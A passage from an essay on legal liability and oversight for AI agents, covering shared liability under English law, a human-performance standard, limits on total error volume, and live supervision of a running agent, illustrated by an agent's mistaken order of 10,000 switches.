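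Dividing responsibility by contribution is fairer, but someone has to work out the shares. The neighbour should not have to wait while a property manager, an agent supplier and a model developer argue about a burst pipe. Where several parties are liable for the same damage, English law already lets her recover the full loss from one of them, who can then claim a contribution from the others.

Reed and colleagues also propose that an agent should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. This would supply the standard that the employee comparison lacks. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar test, requiring self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Reed and colleagues allow for exceptions. Society might accept a diagnostic system slightly worse than a specialist if specialists are scarce and patients would otherwise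 wait for months.

The purchase of 10,000 switches would fail this test, since no competent buyer would order eight years' supply by accident. The standard offers less protection than it seems to for routine work, because agents do so much more of it. A person who answers 40 emails a day and mishandles 1% of them makes about two mistakes in a five-day week. An agent that answers 4,000 a day with the same error rate makes about 200 in the same five days and does a hundred times as much harm. A regulator would therefore need to limit the total number of mistakes as well as the error rate.

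The remaining proposal is oversight while the agent is running. Reviewers would have live access to logs, test results and documentation, a clear route for raising problems, and possibly the authority to suspend the agent. This aims to restore the ability to see and stop an action, but Reed and colleagues accept that only automated supervision could keep up with the agent. The lamp company's manager would then learn of a strange order at midnight only if the supervising software flagged it as strange, and she could cancel it only if the seller had not yet shipped it.
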